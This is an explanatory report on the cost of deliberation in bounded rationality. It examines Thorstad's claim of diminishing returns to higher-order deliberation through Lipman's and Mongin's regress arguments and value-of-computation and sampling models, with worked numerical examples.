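# The cost of deliberation and diminishing returns to deliberative depth

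## Decision problems that include the deciding itself

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited time, memory and computing power make decisions, and how they ought to. The term comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon proposed in 1955 to replace the textbook "economic man", who can calculate everything, with an agent that has only the information and computing power of real organisms.

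A bounded agent, in this sense, is any agent for whom thinking has a cost, and that takes in everybody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Someone who holds a mere 140 logically independent beliefs, and wants to know whether they are consistent, has about 1.4 tredecillion cases to check (a number with 43 digits). A very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (The entry calls these cases pairs of beliefs. They are really the possible combinations of true and false, two to the power of 140.)

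If thinking takes time and effort, an agent has to decide how much of it to do and what kind, and also how to make that decision. David Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, accepts that these questions can continue without end, each about how to decide the one before. But he thinks the higher ones hardly matter to the problems bounded agents face, because they rapidly become harder to solve and solving them soon adds less. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what counts as a higher question.

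### What thinking costs

Under the standard theory of choice, a rational agent maximises expected utility. Take each outcome that an option might lead to, multiply its utility (a number for how much the agent values it) by its probability, and add up:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

If utility equals the amount in euros, a coin toss that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability has an expected utility of 5. If the probability of losing is two thirds instead, the expected utility is 0, so the agent prefers the fair toss.

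The expected utility formula does not include the time spent calculating it. Leonard Savage, who formulated the best-known version of the theory, noticed this problem in 1967, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking or whether the attempt would lead to paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

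Deliberation cost is what thinking uses up: time, effort, computation, and whatever else the agent could have done meanwhile. The economist Frank Knight recognized this cost in a footnote to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He took an example from Alfred Marshall's economics textbook, in which a boy picks and eats berries and has to judge when more of them stop being worth the effort. The boy does not deliberate very far, and Knight considered this reasonable, since "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" whenever working out the answer is more trouble than the answer is worth. In another footnote, Knight describes people who eat bread until they are full because finding the ideal stopping point, just short of full, is too much bother. Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, finds much of Simon's later idea in this account.

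Simon's best-known example of low-effort deliberation is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard. Thorstad imagines a satisficer who needs a hotel room for a conference. She wants to pay less than $150, stay within five miles, have at least three stars and get a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four criteria. Under this method, a $1 room and a $149 room count alike, a rewards programme counts for nothing because it is not on her list, and no saving can make up for a missing breakfast. So she may turn down an excellent $100 room six miles out and end up in a barely passable one at the top of her price range. That room is a poor choice, but her way of choosing may still have been a good one, given the time and effort a full comparison would have taken. Thorstad would judge the choice and the method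 separately, which removes the apparent paradox in Knight's remark.

Knight stopped after comparing the cost of deliberation with its value, but making that comparison also takes deliberation.

### The series D0, D1, D2

Thorstad builds his series from another everyday case, deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the base-level problem, D0, the options are amounts to save, such as $2,000 or $6,000, and a probabilistic model gives the likely effects of each.

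To choose an amount, a saver could repeat last year's, spend an evening on a spreadsheet, pay an adviser, or satisfice by taking the first plan that leaves enough for the rent. D1 keeps the dollar amounts as options and adds procedures like these, each with its own deliberation cost. The saver can also think about which procedure to use, perhaps by recalling how the last spreadsheet turned out or by guessing whether an adviser would earn back the fee. D2 adds such ways of choosing a procedure, D3 adds ways of choosing among those, and so on. A problem's position in the series is its level, and every problem from D1 upwards is a higher-order problem.

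Satisficing easily leads from one level of deliberation to the next. It may save further thought at the time of choosing, but the satisficer needs a standard, an order in which to inspect the options, and some policy for lowering the standard after a run of bad ones. Thorstad points out that people often settle these things by deliberating about them.

He adds in a note that the series describes an agent's situation and need not describe anything in the agent's head. A saver can face D2 without thinking of it as a problem with a list of options.

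Each problem in the series includes the choice of how to deliberate about the previous problem but omits the choice of how to deliberate about itself. The series therefore has no natural stopping place, which is known as the regress problem. Some theorists, including Barton Lipman, answer it with a limit problem, a single problem that contains every option at every level, so that adding another level changes nothing.

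*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) formalises a similar regress. Let U(π) be the utility of a policy π. Finding the policy with the highest U takes too much computation, so the agent instead maximises U′(π) = U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. But U′ doesn't include the cost of maximising U′ itself. The agent can subtract this new cost, C′, but the resulting function has the same problem. Thorstad's series grows by adding options and this one by adjusting payoffs, but in both, each fix reintroduces the problem it was meant to solve.

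Researchers in artificial intelligence use the term metareasoning for reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes the usual design, in which the agent acts on a ground level, solves its problem on an object level, and monitors and controls the solving on a meta-level. These levels correspond roughly to the new options in D0, D1 and D2, and the design has no level for D3.

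The value of computation, which recurs throughout this report, is the expected improvement in the final choice from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. When this value is negative, the step is not worth taking.

### The claim in three parts

Thorstad's claim runs together three statements, and someone could accept any one of them while doubting the others:

1. The cost of solving Di rises rapidly with i.
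2. The benefit that further levels add soon diminishes.
3. High-level problems therefore have little to do with the problems that bounded agents face.

Suppose, to use made-up figures, that thinking about how to save improves a saver's result by $200 and costs her $20 worth of time. Going up to D2 adds $60 and costs $50, and going up to D3 adds $10 and costs $150. She should go as far as D2, but she would lose $140 by going on to D3. If D3 cost only 50 cents, though, it would be worth doing for the $10, and if it added $400, it would be worth the $150. So neither a rising cost nor a shrinking benefit is enough on its own to show that she should stop.

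Thorstad says in one sentence that the cost is "a rapidly increasing function of i" and that the benefit falls off at some level. He doesn't prove either claim, and he gives no figures for how rapidly the cost rises or where the benefit begins to fall off. A footnote refers back to his reasons for thinking that heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, can be rational. Heuristics often balance accuracy and effort better than elaborate methods do, some elaborate methods are beyond people's abilities, and simple rules reliably outperform complex ones in some settings. These reasons bear most directly on the choice of a method for acting, near the bottom of the series. He remarks elsewhere in the paper that D2 is the highest level with good descriptive data in most contexts.

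Other writers have made similar brief remarks about cost. Ortega and colleagues say, without argument, that the problem at a meta-level is "typically harder" than the one below it. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* warns that the computations needed to select a deliberation may be extremely demanding. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* starts from the same worry, that metareasoning is not a practical way to control reasoning if the metareasoning problem is itself too complex. These remarks are about going up one level, whereas the claim about Di is about what happens to the cost as the levels add up.

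The "therefore" in the last part needs more than arithmetic to support it, because a problem can take too much time and effort to be worth solving and still be a problem the agent faces. Thorstad accepts that twelfth-order deliberation might be so demanding and unreliable that the rational choice is to do none of it, yet he still counts the problem as well-posed. On his account, whether an agent faces a problem depends on whether it has options at that level of deliberation that it can take up as a rational agent. The time and effort required are only one thing that might affect that.

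### Three things that "deeper" can mean

"Deeper" thinking and a "richer" problem can mean quite different things. The claim here is about moving up levels, from choosing a savings figure to choosing a method for choosing it, and then to choosing how to choose that method.

Even the word "level" can mislead, because it has a different meaning in game theory. There, a player thinks about what her opponent will do, then about what the opponent expects her to do, and so on. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes a model by Alaoui and Penta in which the player stops as soon as the cost of the next step is at least as great as the improvement in payoff it would bring. The trade-off is much like Thorstad's, but each step adds a thought about other players, and the player may never ask whether her way of thinking is a good one.

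Deliberation also has depth within a level, which is the amount of thinking an agent spends on one problem. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent that picks from a million policies with utilities between 0 and 1, half of them below 0.25. The agent draws policies at random and takes the first that passes a partly random test of whether it is good enough. A single parameter sets how strict the test is. They took 300 samples at each setting. The length of the search grew roughly in proportion to the strictness of the test, while the utility of the chosen policy rose by less and less.

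The arithmetic is easier for a cruder rule that draws K of those policies and keeps the best. Its expected utility is very nearly K/(K + 2), which gives 0.33 for 1 draw, 0.83 for 10, 0.98 for 98 and 0.998 for 1,000. If each draw reduces utility by 0.0002, the value of computation turns negative after the 98th draw.

If an agent habitually makes a thousand draws, the last one improves its expected choice by only about two millionths, so more thinking within the level is nearly worthless. But a brief thought about the method could cut the search to ninety-eight draws and leave the agent about 0.16 better off, before subtracting the effort of that thought. This gain is about eighty thousand times that of the thousandth draw. An experimenter who measured only the draws would see sharply diminishing returns and learn nothing about the value of going up a level to think about the method.

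A problem can also get richer while staying at D0, through a fuller description of the world. Savage called the simplified models that people actually use "small worlds". A saver's model might leave out inflation, the chance of illness, or her employer's matching contributions. Adding such details threatens a regress, which *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) distinguishes from the regress of levels. The first, "turning stones", is that finding out what is relevant may require looking at things that are not. The second, "Hamlet's problem", is that deciding when to stop reasoning seems to require reasoning about the reasoning, and then reasoning about that.

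Suppose the employer matches the saver's contributions dollar for dollar, up to $3,000 a year. Including this fact in D0 could be worth as much as $3,000 a year to her, even if more work on her spreadsheet would gain her nothing and choosing between the spreadsheet and an adviser would have made no difference. Poor returns to calculation, or to levels, would therefore not have been a reason to leave the fact out.

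The reverse inference is no safer. When simple rules that ignore information beat rules that use it, that is a reason not to describe the world more fully at D0, but it is not yet a reason to avoid D2. If the simple rule wins in some settings and loses in others, somebody has to work out which kind of setting this is, and that D2 work might be very worthwhile.

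## Philosophical arguments and existence proofs about the regress

### Savage's digit and Hacking's reply

Savage's person who has to bet on a remote digit of π faces a problem before any question of levels comes up. Suppose the bet pays €10 for naming the right digit. If she treats all ten digits as equally likely, a guess is worth €1 on average. Computing the digit first would raise that to €10, so the computation is worth doing if it costs her less than €9. But standard probability theory rules out this reasoning, because it requires her to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what she knows, and the digit follows from the definition of π. If she obeyed the theory, she would already be certain of the digit, and computing it would have no benefit to weigh against its cost.

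Ian Hacking replied to Savage, also in 1967. He pointed out that the problem arises whenever a person has not worked out something that follows from what she knows, not just with π. He proposed weakening the theory so that her probabilities have to respect only the logic she has worked through so far. She may then give each digit a probability of one tenth, and the €9 comparison makes sense again. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, names this reply as the earliest discussion he knows of his own approach, in which an agent treats some logically impossible states of the world as possible and thinking consists of ruling them out.

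This gives thinking a value, but to make the comparison she still needs to know how long the computation will take. She may have no idea whether her program will need a minute or a week. She could find out by reading about the known algorithms, but she may not know how long that will take either.

### The regress objection to optimal procedures

Economists who model the effort of thinking usually assume that the agent uses the optimal decision procedure, the one that best balances the quality of her choices against the effort of making them. But if she can't pick the best action without effort, she presumably can't pick the best procedure without effort either. Having her choose the best way to choose a procedure leads to the regress problem, because that choice would take effort too.

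Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) credits Sidney Winter's 1975 essay on the theory of the firm with bringing this difficulty into the study of bounded rationality. Winter called the troublesome idea "optimization which takes account of its own cost". Mongin would say that Winter was pointing at a lack of reflective coherence. A principle of choice is reflectively coherent if an agent gets the same advice whether she applies it only to her circumstances or also to her own use of the principle.

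Gilbert Ryle used an older version of the regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. The planning would need earlier planning to make it intelligent, and so on, and Ryle thought this was enough to show that the view is absurd. Mongin disagrees that an infinite series is enough, because many harmless ideas generate one. Game theorists, for example, often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that, and so on. Nobody has to work through this series, since common knowledge has an equivalent definition that doesn't refer to infinity. Mongin considers a regress harmful only if it fails to converge, that is, if adding levels keeps changing the result.

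Lipman and Mongin study different kinds of convergence. Lipman proves that the set of options eventually stops growing, while Mongin argues that the recommended choice often keeps changing indefinitely.

### How Lipman builds the series

In Lipman's example, an agent has two actions. Action 0 pays $100. Action 1 pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so she has all the information she needs, but she can't tell which action is better just by looking.

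The two actions make up D0. Her uncertainty is a set of states, S0, which here contains "prime" and "not prime", one of which is logically impossible. A computation is a function that produces a word for each state, such as a primality test that outputs "prime" or "not prime". A decision procedure either takes an action at once or runs a computation and then, depending on the output, takes an action or runs another computation. D1 is the set of all procedures that use computations about S0. It includes D0 because acting at once counts as a procedure.

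Suppose she thinks the two states equally likely, so either action is worth $100 to her. Testing the number and then taking the better action is worth $150 on average, minus the cost of the test. Lipman includes this cost in the payoff of the procedure and allows the agent to be unsure of it. A further set of states, S1, represents this new uncertainty. Suppose the test is equally likely to take $10 or $80 worth of her time. These costs are invented, as Lipman gives none. The average cost is $45, so testing is worth $105, which is $5 more than acting at once.

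Now she has a reason to find out how long the test will take. D2 contains procedures that use computations about S0 and S1 together. One is to find out the cost first, then run the test if the cost is $10 and take action 0 if it is $80. This procedure is worth $120 on average, minus the cost of finding out. She may be unsure of that cost too, which leads to S2, D3 and so on. Lipman's more everyday examples of options at this level are buying a book of algorithms and learning a new programming language.

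As in Thorstad's account, the series need not be in the agent's head. The modeller constructs it while trying to list every option the agent has. Lipman's main requirement is that adding new options leaves the agent's view of the old ones unchanged. He is looking for a fixed point, a set of options that already contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in it. Such a set gives a limit problem. Once the modeller has found it, Lipman argues, the only sensible assumption is that the agent takes the option she perceives as best, since she has only her perception to go by, though it may be badly wrong.

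No fixed point would exist if the agent could use a computation to answer any yes-or-no question about the states. Each question corresponds to the set of states in which its answer is yes, so three states allow eight questions. Any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members, which means there would always be more questions than states. Each question would give the agent at least one procedure, so there would also be more procedures than states, and the states could not capture all her possible doubts about the procedures. Lipman therefore limits how many of the sets S0, S1, S2 and so on a single computation can draw on, although the limit can be a very large infinite number.

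### Why the first infinite step is not enough

The natural candidate for the limit problem is Dω, which contains the options from all the finite levels. (ω is the first infinite ordinal, which comes after all the whole numbers.) Any procedure in Dω comes from some finite level, so S0, S1, S2 and so on together cover the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

These sets of states also make possible a procedure that Dω lacks, which Lipman calls d*. It begins with a computation about S0, then moves on to one that needs S1, then one that needs S2, and so on. No finite level, such as D17, can contain d*, because d* eventually includes a computation about uncertainty that arises only at a higher level. At any finite level, the agent can ask about the levels below but not about the whole series.

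The same trouble arises even when the agent finishes computing quickly. Lipman's d* goes on computing forever and never reaches an action, but another of his examples, d**, needs no more than two computations. The first has infinitely many possible outputs, say any whole number, which is possible if at least one of the sets of states is infinite. If the output is n, the second computation concerns uncertainty that arises only at level n. No finite level contains the whole procedure, because it includes an instruction for every n. Even a tight limit on how long an agent thinks therefore doesn't restrict the level of the things she thinks about.

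Some similar series do end at ω. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir built one for game theory out of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Lipman explains that theirs is easier to finish because the probability of an event that involves infinitely many levels is the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. One can also shorten d* by following it for n steps and then taking some fixed action, but the value the agent sees in d* need not be the limit of the values she sees in these shortened versions. Lipman found no obvious reason to require that it be. One possible reason is that steps at very high levels hardly matter to the agent, but a proof that relied on this would assume diminishing returns, so it couldn't count as evidence for them.

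### A series long enough to stop

Lipman's solution is to continue past Dω. D(ω+1) adds d*, d** and everything else that uncertainty about the finite levels makes possible. The agent can also be unsure about these new options, so D(ω+2) follows, and so on through the infinite ordinals. But continuing is not enough by itself, because at ω+ω, the next position with no immediate predecessor, a procedure that works through levels ω+1, ω+2 and so on is missing, just as d* was missing from Dω.

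The series stops growing only at a position so far up that no single procedure can draw on levels all the way to it. The relevant measure is cofinality, the length of the shortest sequence of lower positions that has the given position as its limit. Both ω and ω+ω have cofinality ω, since an ordinary endless sequence is enough to approach them. Lipman proves that the series reaches a fixed point at a limit position α if the cofinality of α is greater than two quantities. One is the limit on how many sets of states a computation can draw on. The other is the number of histories that any procedure has, where a history is one possible run of computations together with their outputs. If the language of the outputs has #L words, that number is at most

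1 + #L + (#L)² + (#L)³ + …

Set theory guarantees limit positions with cofinalities as large as one likes, so a suitable α always exists.

Suppose the outputs are English sentences. There are infinitely many of these, but they are countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The histories of any one procedure are then countable too. If each computation also draws on at most countably many levels, the whole procedure uses only countably many levels. Now let the series run through all the ordinals that have only countably many ordinals before them, which gives it uncountably many levels. Any countable list of these ordinals has another one above every entry. The procedure must therefore have appeared in the series already, so the next step adds nothing.

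The argument compares the sizes of infinite sets without describing their contents, so the proof is, as Lipman says, nonconstructive. It shows that a limit problem exists but not how to write down its options, states or payoffs. The theory takes the agent's perceptions as given and has no rule for deriving them from the facts of her situation. Such a rule would be hard to find. Lipman imagines an agent with 45,000 strategies listed in rows, where the strategy in the second row is better than the one in the first whatever happens. She will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the better strategy is moved to row 20,000, she may well not notice, even though the strategies are the same.

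The theorem also does not establish whether the final set of options has a best member, and an infinite set may not have one. For example, if one more step of thinking always made a procedure slightly better, no procedure would be best. Thorstad raises a related worry that a bounded agent may have nothing rational to do in a limit problem unless someone can prove that it has a solution.

Even where a best option exists, Lipman's agent chooses by what he calls her "gut-level" preferences, the view of her options that she has before computing anything. Calculation cannot remove all her uncertainty, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. This is a believable account of how a regress ends, but it makes "optimal" mean only "best as far as she can see at the start".

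### When a shorter series will do

Bounded agents may not need the uncountable series. Lipman shows that Dω is a fixed point after all under three restrictions:

- Each computation has only finitely many possible outputs.
- There is a finite bound on the number of steps.
- There is a finite bound on the number of levels that one computation can draw on.

A procedure then has finitely many histories and uses finitely many levels, so it appears at a finite level, just above the highest one it uses. The restrictions exclude d*, which never ends, and d**, whose first computation has infinitely many outputs. Lipman finds a fixed bound on steps artificial for many problems, because there is usually time for one more computation. But all three restrictions seem reasonable for an agent with limited time and memory.

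The series D1, D2, D3 and so on still never stops growing under these restrictions, and only the whole infinite collection is complete. It could stop at D4, for example, only if the agent had no new uncertainty about the options that D4 adds, including their cost. Lipman rejects this assumption as far too strong. He argues that the sets of states represent the limits of the agent's rationality, so her uncertainty should expand when her options do.

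Lipman is probably right that some uncertainty always remains, but his theorem does not depend on how much. Two states at each level are enough to keep the series going, even if the difference between them is worth less than a cent to the agent. The result is the same for a saver who would lose a fortune by stopping at D2 and for one who would never notice the loss. One can therefore accept his whole argument and still agree with Thorstad that the higher levels hardly matter.

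### Mongin's firm

Mongin adapted his model from a more abstract framework that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. (Lipman, who came across their work only after finishing his own, found both its approach and its conclusions quite different from his.)

A firm has to choose how much to produce, and the best output depends on the wage, e. A rule r assigns an output r(e) to every possible wage. If U is the firm's profit before it pays for any planning, the best first-level rule maximises U(e, r(e)) at each wage. But the firm needs programmers to work out its output, and they want to be paid. At the second level, the firm therefore chooses, for each wage, the first-level rule that maximises

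U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r)

where C₁ is the cost of carrying out the rule. The cost of this second calculation, C₂, enters only at the third level. As in the regress that Ortega and colleagues describe, no level takes account of its own cost.

Mongin then assumes that, other things being equal, a rule costs more the more distinct decisions it contains. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best output is 100 units at a low wage and 60 at a high one. The best first-level rule is "100 if the wage is low, 60 if it is high". But when the wage is low, the rule "always 100" gives the same profit and costs less because it contains only one decision. When the wage is high, "always 60" has the same advantage. So the second level replaces the original rule with "if the wage is low, use 'always 100'; if it is high, use 'always 60'". This rule also contains two decisions, so the third level replaces it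 for the same reason, and so on without end. Mongin concludes that the regress converges only if the best first-level rule sets the same output at every wage.

Thorstad reports this as a finding that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation procedure is constant, and he adds that such procedures are typically irrational because they ignore evidence. The original result is narrower. Because wages and outputs are finite in number, each of Mongin's levels has a best rule, but the levels give conflicting answers. Mongin presents his cost assumption as one easy case among several plausible ones. In his model the same wage affects costs at every level, and he notes that this feature is special and that the regress would change its character completely without it. When the best first-level rule is constant, it gives the highest profit, before planning costs, at every wage. A firm that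 follows this rule is not irrational to ignore the wage, because the wage makes no difference to the best output.

The disagreement between levels may not affect what the firm does. If all constant rules cost the same, the firm produces 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high wage whichever level it follows, and only the rules differ between levels. Thorstad describes a convergence theorem as a proof that, above some level, the rational option always leads to the same base-level action. By that standard, this regress converges immediately. Mongin mentions looser definitions, on which the first-level decisions or their utilities need only approach a limit, but he considers them less plausible. They seem more relevant, though, to an agent who cares only about what she does and what it costs her.

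Mongin says that he has an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and that it works only if the burden of proof is on those who defend optimisation. He also answers several objections, including that people can reason through only a finite number of levels. He replies that an infinite number of levels can fit into a finite time if each is short enough. If the first level took an hour and every later one took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take two hours. But this reply requires the levels to get shorter, which is the opposite of what Thorstad says about cost, and Mongin gives no reason to expect it. If each level instead took twice as long as the one before, the first ten alone would take 1,023 hours.

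He has a better reply, which does not require anyone to go through the levels. Suppose an economist says that people optimise only up to level n. Either they are not really optimising, or the economist means that they optimise unconsciously at the higher levels. To make the second claim, the economist has to specify the costs at those levels, so the regress returns as a problem for the theory.

Mongin responds to the objection that every method of choice leads to a regress by arguing that some of these regresses converge. A firm could optimise up to some level n and, from there on, always accept what the level below recommends. This routine does stop, though it might be grossly inefficient, and Mongin counts it as bounded rationality rather than optimisation.

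### What the proofs assume about costs and benefits

Lipman includes deliberation costs in the agent's payoffs, and Mongin gives each level its own cost function, but neither specifies how costs change from one level to the next. Lipman's theorem holds whether each level's computations cost ten times as much as those of the level below, the same, or a tenth as much. He leaves the size of the costs to complexity theory and studies how an agent chooses computations given their costs. Mongin's assumption compares only rules at the same level, so his regress would continue even if an extra decision at level 50 added only a thousandth of a cent.

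Thorstad's "cost of solving Di" has no direct counterpart in Lipman's model, where choosing from Di costs nothing because the agent can always go by her first impression. To choose more carefully, she has to compute something, and Lipman models that computation as an option at a higher level with its own cost.

One weak conclusion about benefits does follow, which is that the benefit of further levels must eventually dwindle when the stakes are limited. Each set of options contains the one before it, and the agent's view of the old options stays the same, so the best available value can't fall as the series goes on. In the prime-number example, the agent can't reasonably expect more than $150, the average she would get if she could learn for free whether the number is prime. All the higher levels together can therefore add at most $50 to the $100 she starts with, so no more than ten of them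 can add $5 or more each.

The gain from each further level of deliberation does not have to shrink soon or steadily. With the invented costs above, moving from D0 to D1 raises the agent's average payoff by only $5, because the test may be expensive. Moving to D2, where she can find out the cost before she commits, adds as much as $15 more.

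## Mathematical models of when more deliberation stops paying

In the prime-number example, the second level of deliberation could add more than the first only because of the example's invented costs. A more general account of when thinking stops being worthwhile requires a model of what each step costs and how much it improves the choice. Most of these models deal with depth within a level, though some of their results also apply to higher levels.

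### The value of one more step

The artificial intelligence researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of computation in 1991. For an agent who can either act now or first carry out a computation c, it is

VOC(c) = E[max U(a | c)] − max U(a) − cost(c)

Here max U(a) is the expected utility of the action that looks best now. The term max U(a | c) is the expected utility of the action that will look best once she knows the result of c, and E averages this over the results she thinks possible. If no result would change her choice, the first two terms cancel and only the cost remains. An agent who follows this rule runs the most valuable computation available and stops when none has a positive value.

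Suppose an agent has to choose between two answers that she considers equally likely. The right answer pays $100 and the wrong one pays nothing. She can think about the question by drawing samples, which are quick, independent attempts at it, such as recalling a similar case. Each sample points to the right answer with probability 0.7 and costs $3 worth of her time. She draws a fixed number of samples and goes with the majority. (All these figures are invented.)

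| Samples | Chance of being right | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $0 | $50.00 |
| 1 | 0.7 | $3 | $67.00 |
| 3 | 0.784 | $9 | $69.40 |
| 5 | 0.837 | $15 | $68.69 |
| 7 | 0.874 | $21 | $66.40 |
| 15 | 0.950 | $45 | $50.00 |

Her net payoff is highest with three samples. More samples keep improving her accuracy, but too slowly to cover their cost, and with fifteen her net payoff is no better than if she had tossed a coin.

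The table leaves out even numbers because an even number of samples is no more accurate than the odd number just below it. If the second sample agrees with the first, she keeps her answer, and if it disagrees, she has to guess at random. The second sample alone therefore loses her $3. An agent who looks only one step ahead would stop after the first sample with $67, even though the second and third together add $8.40 and cost $6.

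So the value of a computation should include what it makes possible later, which is much harder to calculate. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) describe choosing computations optimally as intractable and look for an approximation. They start with two quantities that are easier to calculate and that the true value of information lies between: its value if the agent had to act immediately afterwards, and the value of perfect information. For the second sample, these are $0 and $30 before subtracting its $3 cost.

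Russell and Wefald's formula, like each of Mongin's levels, leaves out its own cost. An agent who spends $5 worth of time finding out that a $3 sample is not worth drawing would therefore have been better off drawing it.

### One sample may be enough

*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) tries to explain a puzzle about human judgement. When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to guess its total baking time, the median guess is close to the best estimate from real baking times. But individual guesses are scattered, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. This looks like a poor way to reason, because statisticians who estimate a probability distribution by sampling typically use hundreds or thousands of samples.

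Vul and colleagues calculated how many samples an agent should draw if sampling takes time. In one of their examples, a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. She imagines possible traffic conditions, each of which is one sample, and takes the route that is better in most of them. The better route turns out to be right with probability p, which she doesn't know and which is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. Unlike the agent in the table, she can't reach certainty by thinking, because the traffic itself is uncertain. On these assumptions she is right 50% of the time with no samples, 66.7% with one, 70% with three and 71.4% with five, and she can't exceed 75% however many she draws. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement in her accuracy.

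In this model, each sample delays the decision maker's next decision. Suppose that acting takes as long as drawing twenty samples and that mistakes carry no penalty. If she draws three samples instead of one, she is right 5% more often, but each decision takes almost 10% longer, so she earns less per hour. If the penalty for a mistake is as large as the reward for being right, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is still best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

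If a sample takes as long as an action and mistakes carry no penalty, the agent should guess at random without drawing even one sample. Suppose each correct guess earns $1 and half of her guesses are correct. In 100 seconds she can make 100 one-second guesses and expect to earn $50. If she draws one sample before each decision, she has time for only 50 decisions and would have to get every one right to earn the same amount.

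Problems of intermediate difficulty can justify much more thought. Vul and colleagues compare them to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Aiming is worthwhile from across a room, but not from the top of the Empire State Building or when the bin is an inch below your hand. When each sample took very little time, the best number of samples rose to about 70 for decisions on a continuous scale, such as how far to move an arm, and to about 75 for choices among 32 alternatives.

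All of this concerns depth within a level. The calculation assumes the agent already knows the best number of samples, although finding that number is a separate problem. To look for signs that people adjust the number, Vul and colleagues compared 25 earlier experiments in which participants repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. Where participants had more to gain from consistently choosing the more likely outcome, they came closer to doing so, as if they were using more samples (the correlation was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81). This fits the idea that people think more when it matters more. But the researchers inferred the number of samples from the choices and compared different experiments, so the correlation can't show whether any participants had thought about how much to think.

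### Thinking about how many samples to draw

For the agent in the table, D0 contains the two answers, and D1 adds procedures such as "draw one sample" and "draw three". D2 adds the option of working out how many samples to draw. If she normally draws one, finding the best number would raise her payoff from $67 to $69.40. That $2.40 gain is less than the cost of a single sample, so if thinking about the number takes her as long as drawing a sample, she should keep to her habit of drawing one.

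The same thought could be well worth having for an agent with a different habit. One who usually draws fifteen samples would gain $19.40 by switching to three.

She could also think of a better kind of procedure, in which she skips the third sample whenever the first two agree, because it can't change the majority. She is then as accurate as before but draws only 2.42 samples on average, and her net payoff rises to $71.14. That is $4.14 more than she gets from her one-sample habit, so thinking of this procedure would be worthwhile even if it cost as much as a sample.

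She can improve the rule again by sampling until one answer is two samples ahead. If the first two samples disagree, the two answers are equally likely again, so she has the same reason to draw two more samples as she had to draw the first two. With this rule she is right 84.5% of the time and, on average, draws about 3.45 samples and nets $74.14, and no other stopping rule does better with these samples.

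Vul and colleagues found a smaller advantage for stopping early when they compared two stopping rules with fixed numbers of samples. The best versions of these rules used about as many samples as the best fixed number and earned slightly more. When one sample is best, as it often was in their model, stopping early can add little.

D2 can therefore be nearly worthless to an agent who already has a reasonable habit and can only fine-tune it, but quite valuable to one who might discover a better procedure. Thorstad doesn't distinguish these cases when he says that the benefits soon diminish, and his claim seems much more likely to hold for fine-tuning.

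### Why small mistakes about method cost little

Fine-tuning tends to add little because many payoff curves are nearly flat around their highest point. The agent in the table, for example, loses only 71 cents if she draws five samples instead of three.

The same thing happens when an agent divides her time between finding a method and using it, a problem that Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied for computers. Imagine a student who has ten hours for a set of exercises. At first she can do one exercise an hour, and each hour she spends looking for a better method increases her speed by one exercise an hour. (These figures are invented too.) If she spends m hours looking for a method, the number of exercises she completes is

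(1 + m)(10 − m) = 30.25 − (m − 4.5)²

The best choice is 4.5 hours, which gives 30.25 exercises. If she is off by one hour, she loses one exercise, and if she is off by two, she loses four. Her loss grows with the square of her error because the curve is level at the top, so a small error reduces the total very little.

Looking for a method belongs to D2, and thinking about how long to look belongs to D3. Suppose she would spend three hours looking if she went by a rough guess. She would then complete 28 exercises, compared with 10 if she didn't look at all, so D2 gains her 18. Thinking about how long to look could gain her at most another 2.25, before subtracting the time spent thinking. In general, thinking about a choice can gain an agent at most what she would lose by making it without thinking. If her rough guesses are decent, each further level of deliberation can gain her less than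 the one before.

This seems a better argument for the second half of Thorstad's claim than his appeal to the success of heuristics, since it is about levels and not just methods of acting. But it works only if rough guesses are roughly right and the curve is smooth. If the student would otherwise spend no time on finding a method, D3 could let her complete up to 20.25 more exercises. If she must complete at least thirty exercises to pass the course, she has to spend between four and five hours on the method. She would then fail if she guessed three hours, though before that guess would have meant only slightly fewer exercises.

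### A ceiling on the number of levels

The limit on total gains in the prime-number example also leads to a maximum for the number of levels that could be worth using, whatever the shape of the benefits. Let V₀ be the agent's expected payoff if she acts at once and V* her expected payoff if she had perfect information. Suppose she does some thinking at each of n levels, and each costs her at least c. Her payoff is then at most V* − nc. Since she could have had V₀ without any thinking, this is worthwhile only if

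n ≤ (V* − V₀)/c

In the sampling example, V* is $100 and V₀ is $50. If each level of thinking costs at least as much as a $3 sample, no more than 16 levels can be worthwhile, because 17 would cost at least $51, which is more than the $50 difference between V* and V₀.

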